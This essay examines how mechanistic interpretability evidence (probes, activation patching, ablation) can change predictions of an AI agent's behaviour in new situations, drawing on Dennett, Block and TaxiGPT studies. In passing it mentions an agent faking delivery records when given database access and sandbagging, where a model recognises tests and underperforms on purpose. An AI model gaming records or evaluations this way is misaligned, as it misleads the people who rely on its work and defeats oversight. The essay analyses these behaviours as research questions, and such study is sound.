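# Mechanistic evidence as a guide to how AI agents behave in new situations

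## Goal ascriptions, mechanisms and new situations

People usually predict what an AI agent will do by ascribing goals, beliefs and plans to it. An agent here is an AI system that takes a series of actions in an environment, such as a program that steers a vehicle or works through tasks on a computer. Goal ascriptions are quick to make and often right, but they are based on observed behaviour, and people also use them to predict what agents will do in situations nobody has observed. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, provides another kind of evidence about agents, which may help in those situations.

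Suppose a delivery agent drives a van around a city. Its developers test it on a thousand orders, and every time the van reaches the customer by a sensible road, so they say that the agent "plans a route to the customer". The bridge over the river was open in every run. Then the city closes it. If the agent plans routes in the ordinary sense and learns of the closure, the developers can expect the van to go round by the next bridge. But the agent may have just headed in the customer's direction along whatever road lay that way. It could have passed all thousand tests by doing this, and now the van may drive up to the barrier and stay there.

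Real networks with equal test scores have behaved differently in much this way once conditions changed. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers (the type of neural network behind today's language models) on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each network received an origin, a destination and the turns so far, and had to produce the next turn. One learned from shortest routes and another from random routes, and both had a success rate of 99%. The researchers then replaced some of each network's turns with random legal ones. The success rate of the network trained on shortest routes fell to 69% with 1% of turns replaced, and to 8% with 10% replaced. The network trained on random routes still succeeded 97% of the time with half its turns replaced. The experiment changed turns rather than closing a road, so it differs somewhat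 from the bridge case, but "it finds its way to the destination" had described both networks equally well before the change.

### Three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) distinguished three strategies for predicting a system, which he called stances. Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts what a system will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics. A cook does a simple version of this when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores the material and assumes that the system will do what it was designed to do. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gave the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. But if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, its design no longer helps, and the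 predictor has to go back to physics.

The *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then expects it to do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true. For the van, this takes a few seconds. The agent has a street map and an address, and its purpose is to get the parcel there, so the predictor expects it to take the fast road over the bridge.

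Predicting a system's behavior from its design takes much less work than predicting it from physics, and predicting it from intentions takes less still, but each step adds an assumption. Design-stance predictions assume that nothing has broken. Intentional predictions also assume that the design is good enough for the system to pick the rational action, which is why Dennett called them "very precarious". They fail wherever the design has a weakness, and the intentional stance gives the predictor no way to anticipate it. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online summary of his view, points out that a change of circumstances can make an intentional prediction fail, much as submerging a computer in liquid helium makes a prediction from its design fail.

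People use the intentional stance mostly because the alternatives are out of reach. Dennett's example in 1971 was the chess computer. The best programs of the day had already become too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, so a human opponent did better to work out the best move and expect the program to play it. Such a prediction can be useful without being exact. Dennett reckoned that of the many legal moves in a typical position, perhaps half a dozen have anything to be said for them, so the opponent can ignore the rest. He also saw that an ascription is empty unless it yields predictions that the predictor did not already have. One can describe a lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to remain there, but this predicts only that the lectern will stay put, which everybody already knew.

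The case for the intentional stance is, if anything, stronger for neural networks. The chess program's programmer could in principle read its code, but nobody wrote the delivery agent's way of choosing roads. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. For most purposes, people therefore have to describe such a system in terms of goals. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) thinks such descriptions will probably remain central to how people understand AI systems. He prefers "goal" to "desire" and "model of the world" to "belief" because the plainer words do not require the system to have a mind. Philosophers dispute what a goal ascription commits its user to, but the van's developers can make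 their prediction without settling that.

### What counts as a new situation

The standard definition of "new" comes from statistics. For inputs X and correct outputs Y, the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines test data as *in-distribution* when the joint probability P(X, Y) is the same in testing as in training, and *out-of-distribution* when it differs. In one common special case, covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct output for any given input stays the same. This happens, for example, when a delivery firm starts to receive more orders from the suburbs.

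Taken literally, this makes nearly everything out-of-distribution, since the traffic on any given day never has quite the same statistics as the traffic in the test set. A looser usage is more useful for predicting how agents behave. A situation is in-distribution if it comes from the same range of situations as the training or test cases under discussion, and out-of-distribution if it lies outside that range in a way that may affect behaviour.

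A situation is new only relative to a stated range. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) re-examined the taxi network trained on wandering rides, which they call TaxiGPT, using a stress test in which it had to connect more distant points. Its training rides began 9 moves from their goal, while the pairs in the stress test lay a median of 32 moves apart. The map was the same, so the stress test counts as in-distribution if the range is defined by the map, but not if it is defined by trip length. Trip length mattered, since on 8.5% of the long rides the network produced a turn that the real streets do not allow. Its internal signal for the taxi's position weakened sharply when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go, a condition that covers 0.1% of ordinary cases and 5.4% of those in the stress test.

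Training may also cover different situations from testing. If the delivery agent encountered hundreds of closed bridges in training, a closure is familiar to the agent even though it is new to the testers, so the developers can be much less concerned about it.

Situations can also be new to the van in at least three respects. Some have *new surface features*, as when the city repaints the bridge or the firm that supplies the map changes its colours, but the agent's available actions and their results stay the same. Others involve *new consequences of actions*. After a closure, for example, the turn onto the ramp leads to a barrier, although it led to the far bank in every test. Others offer *new opportunities*. If an update gave the agent access to the order database, it could mark a parcel as delivered without delivering it. None of the thousand road tests offered that option, so none of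 them is direct evidence of whether the agent would take it.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, have a finer scheme for agents that learn from reward. They split a single step of interaction into five components, any of which can change:

- the state in which the agent starts,
- the way that state appears to the agent,
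- the way the agent's policy produces actions,
- the next state to which an action leads,
- the reward.

Repainting the bridge changes how the state appears, and closing it changes where an action leads. New opportunities are harder to classify this way, although an earlier scheme that Wibowo and colleagues describe includes the set of available actions. Their main warning is that coping with one kind of change doesn't show that an agent will cope with another. When they changed one component at a time in small grid worlds, the ranking of three learning algorithms depended on which component they changed, and they found a similar pattern in published benchmarks. So a van that copes with a repainted bridge may still fail when the bridge is closed.

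Outside the laboratory, these changes tend to occur together. A closed bridge has flashing lights in front of it and no longer leads to the other side, and there may be a temporary ferry. If the van stops, the developers cannot tell from that alone which change caused it.

### Looking at the mechanism

A neural network's *weights* are numbers set by training that stay fixed while the trained network runs. Its *activations* are the intermediate results it computes for each input, layer by layer. A *mechanism* is the set of internal parts and operations that produce some behaviour, described at the level of the computation they carry out. Dennett noticed that one can divide up a chess computer at several levels: into transistors and switches, into multipliers and dividers, or into parts that generate strategies and parts that test their consequences. Interpretability researchers usually want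 a description closest to the last of these. Self-driving vans can share a mechanism even if their chips differ, and can have different mechanisms even if their chips are the same. For example, one van might use a heuristic (a rule that goes straight from features of the present situation to an action) while another with the same chip uses lookahead (in which the value of future states affects the present choice).

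Beckmann and colleagues describe TaxiGPT at this level. They report that one pattern of activations encodes the taxi's current intersection, raising the scores of turns that are legal there and lowering the scores of the others. A second pattern, which they call the goal compass, encodes the direction of the destination and raises the scores of turns that lead towards it. Together, the two patterns influence which turn scores highest.

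Researchers produce such descriptions with a few basic techniques. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a piece of information from the network's activations. To build one, researchers run the network on many rides for which they know the taxi's position, record the activations at one layer, and train the classifier to predict the intersection from those activations alone. They then test it on rides that weren't used in training. Beckmann and colleagues tried both probes and a simpler method based on differences between average activations. The simpler method did best, and at layer 18 of 48 it identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

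A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Evening camera images are darker, so a probe might well read the time of day from the delivery agent's activations even if the time has never affected where the van turns. Barez and colleagues make the same point more generally, and add that a probe can contribute to a causal claim once researchers intervene on what it has found.

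*Activation patching* is one such intervention, and it requires two inputs. Suppose the delivery agent turns left onto the bridge with probability 0.10 on order A, and with probability 0.90 on order B, which comes from a customer across the river. The researcher runs order A again, but replaces some of the activations at one layer with those from order B and lets the rest of the computation run normally. If the probability of a left turn rises to 0.74, the patch has closed (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.8 of the gap, so the replaced activations carry most of what made the two runs differ. A ratio near 0 would mean that they contributed little to the difference. Barez and colleagues warn that the ratio can fall above 1 or below 0, and that it is unreliable when the two original runs barely differ.

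Beckmann and colleagues used a method closely related to patching on TaxiGPT. They shifted the encoded position to an intersection next to the goal, rather than copying activations from another ride, and checked whether the network's next turn was the one that would reach the goal from there. The edit worked in at least one eligible case for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. One success per intersection is a lenient standard, but success at so many intersections would be hard to explain if the position code played no part in choosing turns.

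*Ablation* means removing or neutralising a component, for instance by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many inputs, and measuring what the network can no longer do. When Beckmann and colleagues ablated the goal compass, TaxiGPT still made legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant destinations. Since damage to almost any part of a network might hurt its performance somewhat, Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the result with the effect of ablating random components of the same size.

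The techniques also work in combination. TaxiGPT could work out where the taxi is by replaying the whole list of turns at every step, or by updating a running estimate. To find out which it does, Beckmann and colleagues erased different parts of the record and then tried to read the current intersection from the activations. Erasing the past positions made the intersection harder to read, while erasing the past turns did not, as one would expect if the network keeps a running estimate.

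## The argument that internal evidence can revise a goal ascription

Suppose the van's developers use these techniques on its network. They find that before each turn, the activations encode the junction the van will reach several turns later, and that editing this code makes the van turn differently. They still haven't tested the van with a closed bridge, but it seems reasonable for them to become more confident that it would go round by another one. The reasoning behind this has four premises:

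1. People use a goal ascription to predict what an agent will do in untested situations, so the ascription can be wrong about those situations even if it fits every test.
2. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour in the tests and different behaviour in a new situation.
3. Internal evidence can favour one of these mechanisms where the tested behaviour does not.
4. The favoured mechanism will still operate in the new situation.

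So internal evidence can rationally change the prediction, and with it the goal ascription.

Premise 4 concerns *carry-over*, meaning that a mechanism continues to produce the behaviour in a new situation. The argument does not require the van to have a mind. It also allows the evidence to move the forecast in either direction. If the developers had found a simple rule for heading towards the customer, they would have had reason to expect the van to stop at the barrier.

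### Where the argument comes from

The first two premises appear in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, an essay about AI risk that was online by December 2018. It compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One uses the board and the rules to search for the best move with the minimax algorithm, which assumes that the opponent will also play as well as possible. The other looks up its move in a giant table with an entry for every position. Both play the same moves until the rules change so that three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, while the one with the table loses to almost anyone. "It is trying to win" had fitted both programs until then, but according to the essay, the point of saying so was to predict what they would do in circumstances like these. Reading their code would have revealed the difference between them, which no number of games under the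 old rules could have shown.

The step from there to internal evidence came up in August 2021 on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post by the research fellow jbkjr, defends the view that a system is an agent to the extent that the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah mostly agreed, but he thought this view left a gap in arguments about AI risk. According to those arguments, an AI system will do something new after its release that causes human extinction, because it is pursuing the wrong goal. If "pursuing a goal" only means that the intentional stance predicts the system's behaviour, Shah asked, why expect the stance to keep working in a case so unlike anything observed before? He wrote that arguments about AI risk need something else, such as mechanistic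 details of the system's implementation, extrapolation from empirical trends, or analysis of its inductive biases (the kinds of solution that its training tends to favour).

In reply, jbkjr wrote that one could require an intentional model to keep predicting well out-of-distribution. Such a model should ideally mirror the causal process behind the behaviour as closely as possible, which requires further assumptions about the system's cognitive architecture and inductive biases. In jbkjr's view, these assumptions supplement the intentional stance rather than replace it. Shah agreed.

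Shah raised the problem and named mechanistic details as one possible answer, and jbkjr explained that they might be an answer because the mechanism causes the behaviour. Neither set out the four premises or worked out how much a finding should change a forecast. On carry-over, jbkjr only hoped that the extra assumptions would hold in the context at issue.

Shah's list also shows that there are alternatives to internal evidence. The essay on goal-directed behaviour gives the example of OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. Someone who knows that it learned by playing against itself can guess, without looking inside the network, that it never met certain tactics, such as standing still to turn invisible, and that it would probably cope badly with them.

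Philosophers have since made related claims in journals. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that people can anticipate how a system will respond to new inputs only if they understand its functional organisation, meaning the organised activities of its working parts. They add that whether it is reasonable to describe a language model as having knowledge arguably depends on its internal structure. This is close to the argument's conclusion about goal ascriptions.

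One of Kästner and Crook's examples is CLIP, an image model that learned to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook write that no one could have foreseen this from ordinary reliability testing. But researchers found neurons inside CLIP that respond to both images and text, and anyone who knows about these neurons can easily predict that written labels will cause the model to misclassify images. CLIP classifies pictures and has no obvious goals, so the case supports the premises about mechanisms more than the conclusion about goals. It would also be stronger evidence if the researchers had found the neurons first and predicted the failure from them, since it is easier to explain a known failure than to predict a new one.

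Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, is harsher about behavioural methods. He argues that engineers at Microsoft took a wrongheaded, black-box approach to studying GPT's intelligence, and he recommends studying the model's activations and weights instead. His paper is about how to judge a model's intelligence, though, so it bears only indirectly on forecasts of what an agent will do.

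### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the premises fit together. The developers consider two hypotheses about the van. One is that it is a planner, which uses lookahead to work out where the available roads lead and chooses one that reaches the customer. The other is that it is a heuristic agent, which takes whichever road points most directly towards the customer. The developers have no reason to favour either hypothesis, so they give each an initial probability of 0.5.

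By Bayes' rule, new evidence should multiply the odds between two hypotheses by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. The two kinds of van were equally likely to pass the thousand tests, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and each hypothesis keeps its probability of 0.5.

Then comes the internal finding, the code for a junction several turns ahead. Say that the developers would find it with probability 0.8 in a planner and 0.2 in a heuristic agent. The second figure is above zero because the method might mislead them, or because a network might encode a later junction and still choose most of its turns by a heuristic. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the odds go from 1:1 to 4:1. Written out in full:

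P(planner | finding) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

To turn this into a forecast, the developers need to know what each kind of van would do at the closed bridge. Suppose that a planner takes the detour with probability 0.95, since it might fail to notice the closure, and that a heuristic agent does so with probability 0.10, since another bridge might happen to lie in roughly the right direction. The probability of a detour is then:

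- before the finding, 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.525
- after the finding, 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78

The figure of 0.78 applies only if the mechanism from the tests also operates at the closed bridge. If the developers give that a probability of 0.7, and keep their old forecast of 0.525 for the case where it doesn't, they get 0.7 × 0.78 + 0.3 × 0.525 ≈ 0.70.

Keeping the old forecast for that case is only a convenience. The developers might instead expect a van whose usual mechanism has broken down to take the detour one time in five. They would then have to adjust the forecast they made without the finding in the same way, because it also assumed that the mechanisms were working. The forecast would be about 0.43 without the finding and 0.61 with it. Both are lower than before, but the finding still adds about 0.18.

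The developers might also look for the code and fail to find it. This failure has a probability of 0.2 under the planner hypothesis and 0.8 under the heuristic one, so the probability of the planner hypothesis would drop to 0.2. The forecast would fall to 0.27, or to about 0.35 with the original allowance for carry-over.

### What each premise contributes

The rise in the forecast from 0.525 to about 0.70 is the product of three numbers:

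0.7 (carry-over) × 0.3 (rise in the planner's probability) × 0.85 (gap between the two detour probabilities) ≈ 0.18

If any of them is zero, the finding makes no difference to the forecast.

The gap of 0.85 comes from premise 2, that the mechanisms behave differently in the new situation. Suppose the city had repainted the bridge instead of closing it, and either kind of van would cross it with probability 0.95. The forecast would then be 0.95 with or without the finding. Under premise 2, the tests also leave open which mechanism the van has, which is why the planner's probability was still 0.5 when the finding arrived. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits on what behaviour alone can establish about agents with a world model, an internal representation of how the environment changes.

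Premise 3 says that internal evidence can favour one mechanism. How much that evidence raises the planner's probability depends on exactly what the developers find. Suppose they had found only that the activations encode the customer's direction, like the goal compass in TaxiGPT. A heuristic agent needs that information at least as much as a planner does, so the likelihood ratio would be about 1 and the forecast would stay at 0.525.

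A code for a later junction is better evidence, but it is weaker if only a probe has found it, because a probe cannot show that the network uses the code. The 2025 review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses. If the developers had only a probe result, they might give that result a probability of 0.6 under the heuristic hypothesis instead of 0.2. The probability of the planner hypothesis would then rise only to 0.57, and the forecast, before any allowance for carry-over, to 0.59.

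Researchers often use interventions to identify a *circuit*, a part of the network that seems to be responsible for some task. But the same review reports that a circuit can match the whole network's behaviour well on average across a dataset and still match it poorly on individual inputs. This matters to the van's developers because they are forecasting what one particular van will do in front of one barrier.

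The 0.7 comes from premise 4. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they want to know whether a treatment that worked in a controlled study will work in a different population. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) notes that proponents of evidence-based medicine and some philosophers of science seem to agree that knowing the mechanism can help, but argues that this use of mechanisms has four often overlooked problems.

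*Models and mechanisms*, a paper about extrapolating from animals to humans, describes two challenges that apply almost unchanged to the van. The first is to justify extrapolating when the animal and the human differ in ways that affect the outcome. The van's developers know that a closed bridge differs from the tests in ways that might affect the network. The second is to establish that the animal is a suitable model with only limited information about humans. The developers likewise have little information about how the network operates at a closed bridge, or they would not need a forecast. The example simplifies the problem further by giving both mechanisms the same chance of carrying over. Lookahead might break down more or less easily than a steering rule, and only experiments on real networks can settle this.

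Premise 1 has no number of its own, but without it there would be no forecast to change. If "the van plans a route to the customer" only summarised the thousand test drives, it would remain accurate even if the van stopped at the barrier, and the internal finding would have no bearing on it. But hardly anyone uses goal ascriptions only as summaries. Even Dennett, who tied them to patterns in behaviour, valued them for the predictions they yield.

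### From the forecast to the ascription

If the planner's probability drops to 0.2, the developers should probably stop saying that the van plans routes and say instead that it heads in the customer's direction. They could still use goal language loosely, as people do when they say that water wants to run downhill, but they should no longer use it to predict what the van will do at a closed bridge.

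*Folk-Psychological Explanations*, a philosophical text about when it is legitimate to describe a system in terms of its intentions, has a stricter test called the unity condition. Describing a system this way picks out a pattern in its behaviour. The system fails the condition if a single mechanism accounts for exactly that pattern and passes easily if the pattern draws on thousands of different mechanisms, with many cases in between. By this standard, discovering that one steering rule produces all the van's turns would count against describing the van in terms of goals at all, even in situations where such a description predicts the turn correctly.

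Some ascriptions are so similar that there may be no fact about which one is correct, and then internal evidence could not decide between them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of someone who gets to the office without a keycard and says that it is at home. We could say this person believes that it is in the bedroom, in the cupboard, or on a flat surface somewhere, and many such attributions might give identical predictions in every situation that anyone cares about.

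Whether two goal ascriptions are worth telling apart depends on which new situations the developers have in mind. The van's goal could be to deliver the parcel or to get the parcel recorded as delivered. Both ascriptions lead to the same forecast at the closed bridge, but the difference matters if an update gives the van access to the order database.

### The modest and the strong conclusion

The argument's conclusion is only that internal evidence is relevant, because it can rationally change a forecast that the tests left open. The four premises do not support the stronger conclusion that internal evidence outranks behaviour and that developers should therefore go with it whenever the two conflict.

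Suppose the developers close a street on a test track and send the van towards it. In this invented example, a planner takes the detour with probability 0.95 and a heuristic agent with probability 0.10. One successful detour then has a likelihood ratio of 9.5, so a single well-chosen drive is stronger evidence of planning than the internal finding, which had a ratio of only 4. If the van stops at the barrier instead, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.90, or 1 to 18, and the probability that it is a planner falls from 0.8 to about 0.18 despite the finding. The developers would be right to give the drive more weight than the finding even if all four premises were true.

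The strong conclusion requires another premise, for instance that internal methods separate the mechanisms better than any test the developers could run. This may be true of some agents. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* mentions sandbagging, in which a model intentionally underperforms on an evaluation. An agent that can recognise tests and adjusts its behaviour to them may produce the same results whatever its goals are. The likelihood ratio for the tests is then close to 1, and even a moderately good internal finding outweighs them. But the developers would need evidence that their agent adjusts its behaviour in this way.

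Some of the argument's supporters go beyond the modest conclusion. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, jbkjr writes that understanding the implementation seems the best way to predict how a system will generalise to new inputs. Kästner and Crook go further, claiming that *only* an understanding of functional organisation makes such predictions possible. That looks too strong, because knowledge of OpenAI Five's training was enough for a forecast about unfamiliar tactics. In practice, they recommend studying mechanisms as a complement to rigorous testing, because nobody can test every input. In an article on medicine, Howick comes to a conclusion much like the modest one: mechanistic reasoning is more problematic than people have assumed, but it can and should serve as evidence where its problems can be overcome.

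Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue by contrast that internal methods are too fragile to establish what language models believe, want or intend. For example, a probe might detect the same signal whether a model believes a claim or merely accepts it, meaning that it treats the claim as good enough to act on. Philosophers tell the two apart by looking across contexts, because acceptance varies with the practical stakes while belief responds to evidence. Friedman and Duede also cite a truth probe trained on affirmative statements that failed to generalise to negated ones. They want to put behavioural tests across many contexts first and use mechanistic tools alongside them. Their position rules out the strong conclusion but is compatible with the modest one.

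Their objection does make premise 3 harder to satisfy. The developers need some basis for saying that a planner would show the code with probability 0.8 and a heuristic agent with probability 0.2. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out that attempts to find goals inside a network depend on what its internal states mean, and activations do not come with labels. The developers could estimate the two probabilities by studying networks already known to be planners or heuristic agents, but unless somebody built those networks by hand, they would know this largely from the networks' behaviour. Activation patching also depends on behaviour, since researchers judge a patch by how much it changes the network's output. So even a purely internal finding gets part of its weight from earlier observations of what networks do.

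## What a goal ascription claims about untested situations

The argument's first premise is that a goal ascription implies predictions about untested situations, so it can be wrong about them. This is less obvious on some accounts of what goals are. If having a goal just means behaving in a certain way, and the van has behaved that way a thousand times, it is hard to see how looking inside its network could count against the ascription.

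### Goals as patterns in behaviour

In *True Believers*, Dennett describes two views of belief that people tend to treat as the only options. On the first, whether somebody believes there is milk in the fridge is like whether they have caught a virus. It is a fact about what is inside them, and a good enough science of the brain could establish it even if they refused to talk. On the second, it is more like whether somebody has style, which depends partly on the interests of the person asking.

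Dennett takes something from both. He thinks that belief is an objective matter, but that we can confirm it only by seeing how well the intentional stance predicts behaviour. For him, a true believer is any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from that stance. Having a particular belief means being such a system and having that belief included in the most predictive interpretation of it. He treats desires the same way, so this account, which philosophers call interpretationism, also covers goals.

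"Reliably" is ambiguous. It could cover only the predictions that somebody has made and checked. On this *record reading*, "it plans routes" only summarizes the thousand drives, so neither a later stop at a barrier nor any internal evidence could show that the claim was wrong.

On a *counterfactual reading*, "reliably" also covers what the van would have done in circumstances that never arose. If the van would have stopped at a closed bridge, then "it plans routes" was already false, or at least less true than it seemed, while the bridge was open. Internal evidence can support or undermine the ascription because it is evidence about what the van would have done.

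Dennett's examples fit the counterfactual reading better. He imagines Martians who can predict everything on Wall Street from the movements of particles, including exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. Dennett argues that they still miss a real pattern unless they see that countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Those other movements never happened, so the pattern is partly a fact about what would have happened if they had.

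Dennett's discussion of thermostats has a similar implication. A simple thermostat could control a water tank or a train just as well if someone changed its attachments, so its states have little to do with heat in particular. The more senses, knowledge and ways to act the device has, the harder it is to move it to another job without it registering the change. Dennett writes that a rich enough system, placed in a changed environment, will enter a new state in which it operates effectively there, which is a claim about environments the system has not yet encountered.

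In his later essay *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett says that a pattern exists in data when some description of the data is more efficient than listing every item. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, explains that Dennett appeals to real patterns to deny that his view reduces beliefs to useful fictions. But efficiency doesn't decide between the two descriptions of the van, which differ only in what they imply about drives that did not take place. "It plans routes" and "it heads towards the customer" are both far shorter than a list of every turn in a thousand drives, and Dennett accepts that the same behaviour can contain more than one pattern.

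The counterfactual reading needs a limit because, as Dennett grants, no system is predictable in every circumstance. A goal ascription therefore covers a limited range of situations, which people usually leave unstated. The van's developers would still say it plans routes even if it fails with mud on its cameras, but they probably meant the claim to cover road closures. On this reading, ascribing the goal means claiming that the van would act as a route-planner would across some range of situations, including ones nobody has tried. The first premise is true of such claims, but not of ascriptions on the record reading.

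### A machine that looks up its replies

Even on the counterfactual reading, the ascription depends only on behaviour. If the van would act like a planner throughout the range, interpretationists will call it one, whatever is inside it. The philosopher Ned Block rejects this kind of view for intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He defends *psychologism*, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, even though only one of them is intelligent.

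Block's argument uses an imaginary machine that takes the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. English has a finite number of words, so the number of conversations anyone could type in an hour is also finite. Block supposes that a large team has written out all those in which one party's remarks make sense, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and has stored them in the machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

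This machine would respond sensibly to anything the judge typed, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Nobody who knew the man's method would call him a brilliant player, even though his games are brilliant.

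Block doesn't require intelligent beings to think as humans do. He says that if we met Martians who wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their psychology works differently. He claims only that some kinds of processing disqualify a system from being intelligent.

*True Believers* appeared in the same year and suggests a reply to Block, though it was not written as one. Dennett argues that his criterion for belief, which looks shallow, severely limits what a believer can be like inside. When engineers give a system ten per cent more inputs or more things to do, its internal complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude, a problem called combinatorial explosion. The brain is finite, compact and fast, so it must have some efficient way of representing things, and a stored list of replies is about as inefficient as a method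 can be. Block gives figures for his own machine, though he admits one is arbitrary. If there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup>, more than the number of particles in the universe.

Block answers that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so his machine only has to be logically possible. He adds that anyone who amends the definition to require that a system avoid combinatorial explosion is setting a condition on its internal processing, and so accepts psychologism. This seems right, but interpretationists don't have to amend their definition. They can say that the lookup machine would count as a believer if it could exist, and that the idea seems absurd to us because the lookup devices we know are so limited. Dennett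 was willing to accept such conclusions. Shevlin quotes him as saying that a more general theory is worth "the price of a few recalcitrant intuitions".

### What the mechanism is evidence of

The van's developers don't need to resolve that dispute. Block claims that whether a system is intelligent depends on its mechanism, even when comparing two systems that would behave identically in every situation. The developers claim that the van's mechanism is evidence about what the van will do. Block's example cannot support their claim, because he stipulates that looking inside the machine would not change anyone's forecast of its replies.

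Without the stipulation, knowing the mechanism helps with forecasting. Block considers the objections that his machine could not discuss news from after the team finished its work, and that it would run out of replies after an hour. He answers that the team could update the recordings or write longer ones, which is reasonable for his purpose. But someone who knew how the machine worked could have predicted both failures, which a judge who had read only its transcripts might have missed.

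Real systems are more likely to combine some stored conversations with some shortcuts. Block suggests a smaller machine that has a modest number of stored conversations and uses tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s imitation psychiatrist. That program searched for keywords such as "father" and gave a stock reply to each. If nothing else worked, it might reply, "Who is the psychiatrist here, you or me?" It did well in short conversations, but anyone who knew about the keywords could quickly write remarks that would defeat it.

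The developers can make a more exact forecast by counting the entries that a complete table of routes would need. Suppose the city has 2,000 junctions. A table with one route for every pair of start and destination needs about 4 million entries, which would fit easily in the van's memory. But if each of 100 roads can be open or closed, there are 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, combinations of closures, and a complete table would need around 5 × 10<sup>36</sup> entries. Because of this combinatorial explosion, if the developers find that the van relies on stored routes, they can infer that it lacks entries for nearly all of these combinations. If the van copes with closures all over the city, it must be doing something besides looking up whole routes. This is an instance of Dennett's constraint on what a believer can be like inside.

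An interpretationist can therefore reject Block's claim and accept the developers'. Block mentions Gilbert Ryle's view that an object's brittleness is merely the fact that it breaks easily, not a hidden state of the object. Someone who agrees with Ryle can still check a window for hairline cracks, because cracks are a reason to expect the window to break, even though they are not the brittleness itself. Similarly, a code for later junctions could be evidence that the van will behave like a planner, even for someone who thinks planning is just behaving like a planner.

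Philosophers have disagreed about what evidence an interpreter may use. Chalmers contrasts Donald Davidson, who allowed the interpreter only facts about behaviour, with David Lewis, who allowed all physical facts about the person. He adds a version for AI, in which the interpreter works from the system's algorithm and computational states. The disagreement matters less if "behaviour" includes what a system would do in untested situations. No interpreter has observed all of that, so even someone who thinks only behaviour counts would find internal evidence useful.

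Dennett separates the pattern in people's behaviour from the hypothesis that a similar pattern exists in their brains. He thinks the behavioural pattern is beyond serious doubt, while the reasons to believe in the brain pattern are good but not overwhelming. Failing to find anything like the sentence "reach the customer" inside the van's network would therefore not refute the ascription. But he also distinguishes having a good predictive strategy from knowing why it works. Developers who know why the strategy works for the van can better predict when it will stop working.

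### Withdrawing, narrowing and replacing

If internal evidence changes the forecast, the developers can revise the ascription in three ways. The first is to *withdraw* it and stop describing the van in terms of that goal or plan. If the van turned out to replay stored routes, for example, it might be simplest to describe the table of routes instead.

They can also *narrow* it, keeping its content but reducing the range of situations to which it applies. TaxiGPT's internal signal for the taxi's position weakened late in some long rides, so "it navigates to the destination" could be kept for short rides but not for those long ones. Ascriptions to people sometimes need narrowing too. Shevlin discusses the Capgras delusion, in which patients believe that an impostor has replaced a close family member. They often hold this belief strongly but don't connect it to their other beliefs, for instance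 by explaining who made the switch or why. Ascribing the belief to them presumably predicts what they will say about the relative better than it predicts their other conclusions. But defenders can keep any ascription by shrinking its range to the cases already tested, and then it predicts nothing new.

Finally, the developers can *replace* the ascription with one with different content. Shevlin gives the example of a colleague who regularly buys lottery tickets. The colleague seems to want to win, but he may be keeping a promise to a dead relative. Both ascriptions fit his purchases so far, but lead to different predictions about whether he would keep buying if the prizes became tiny.

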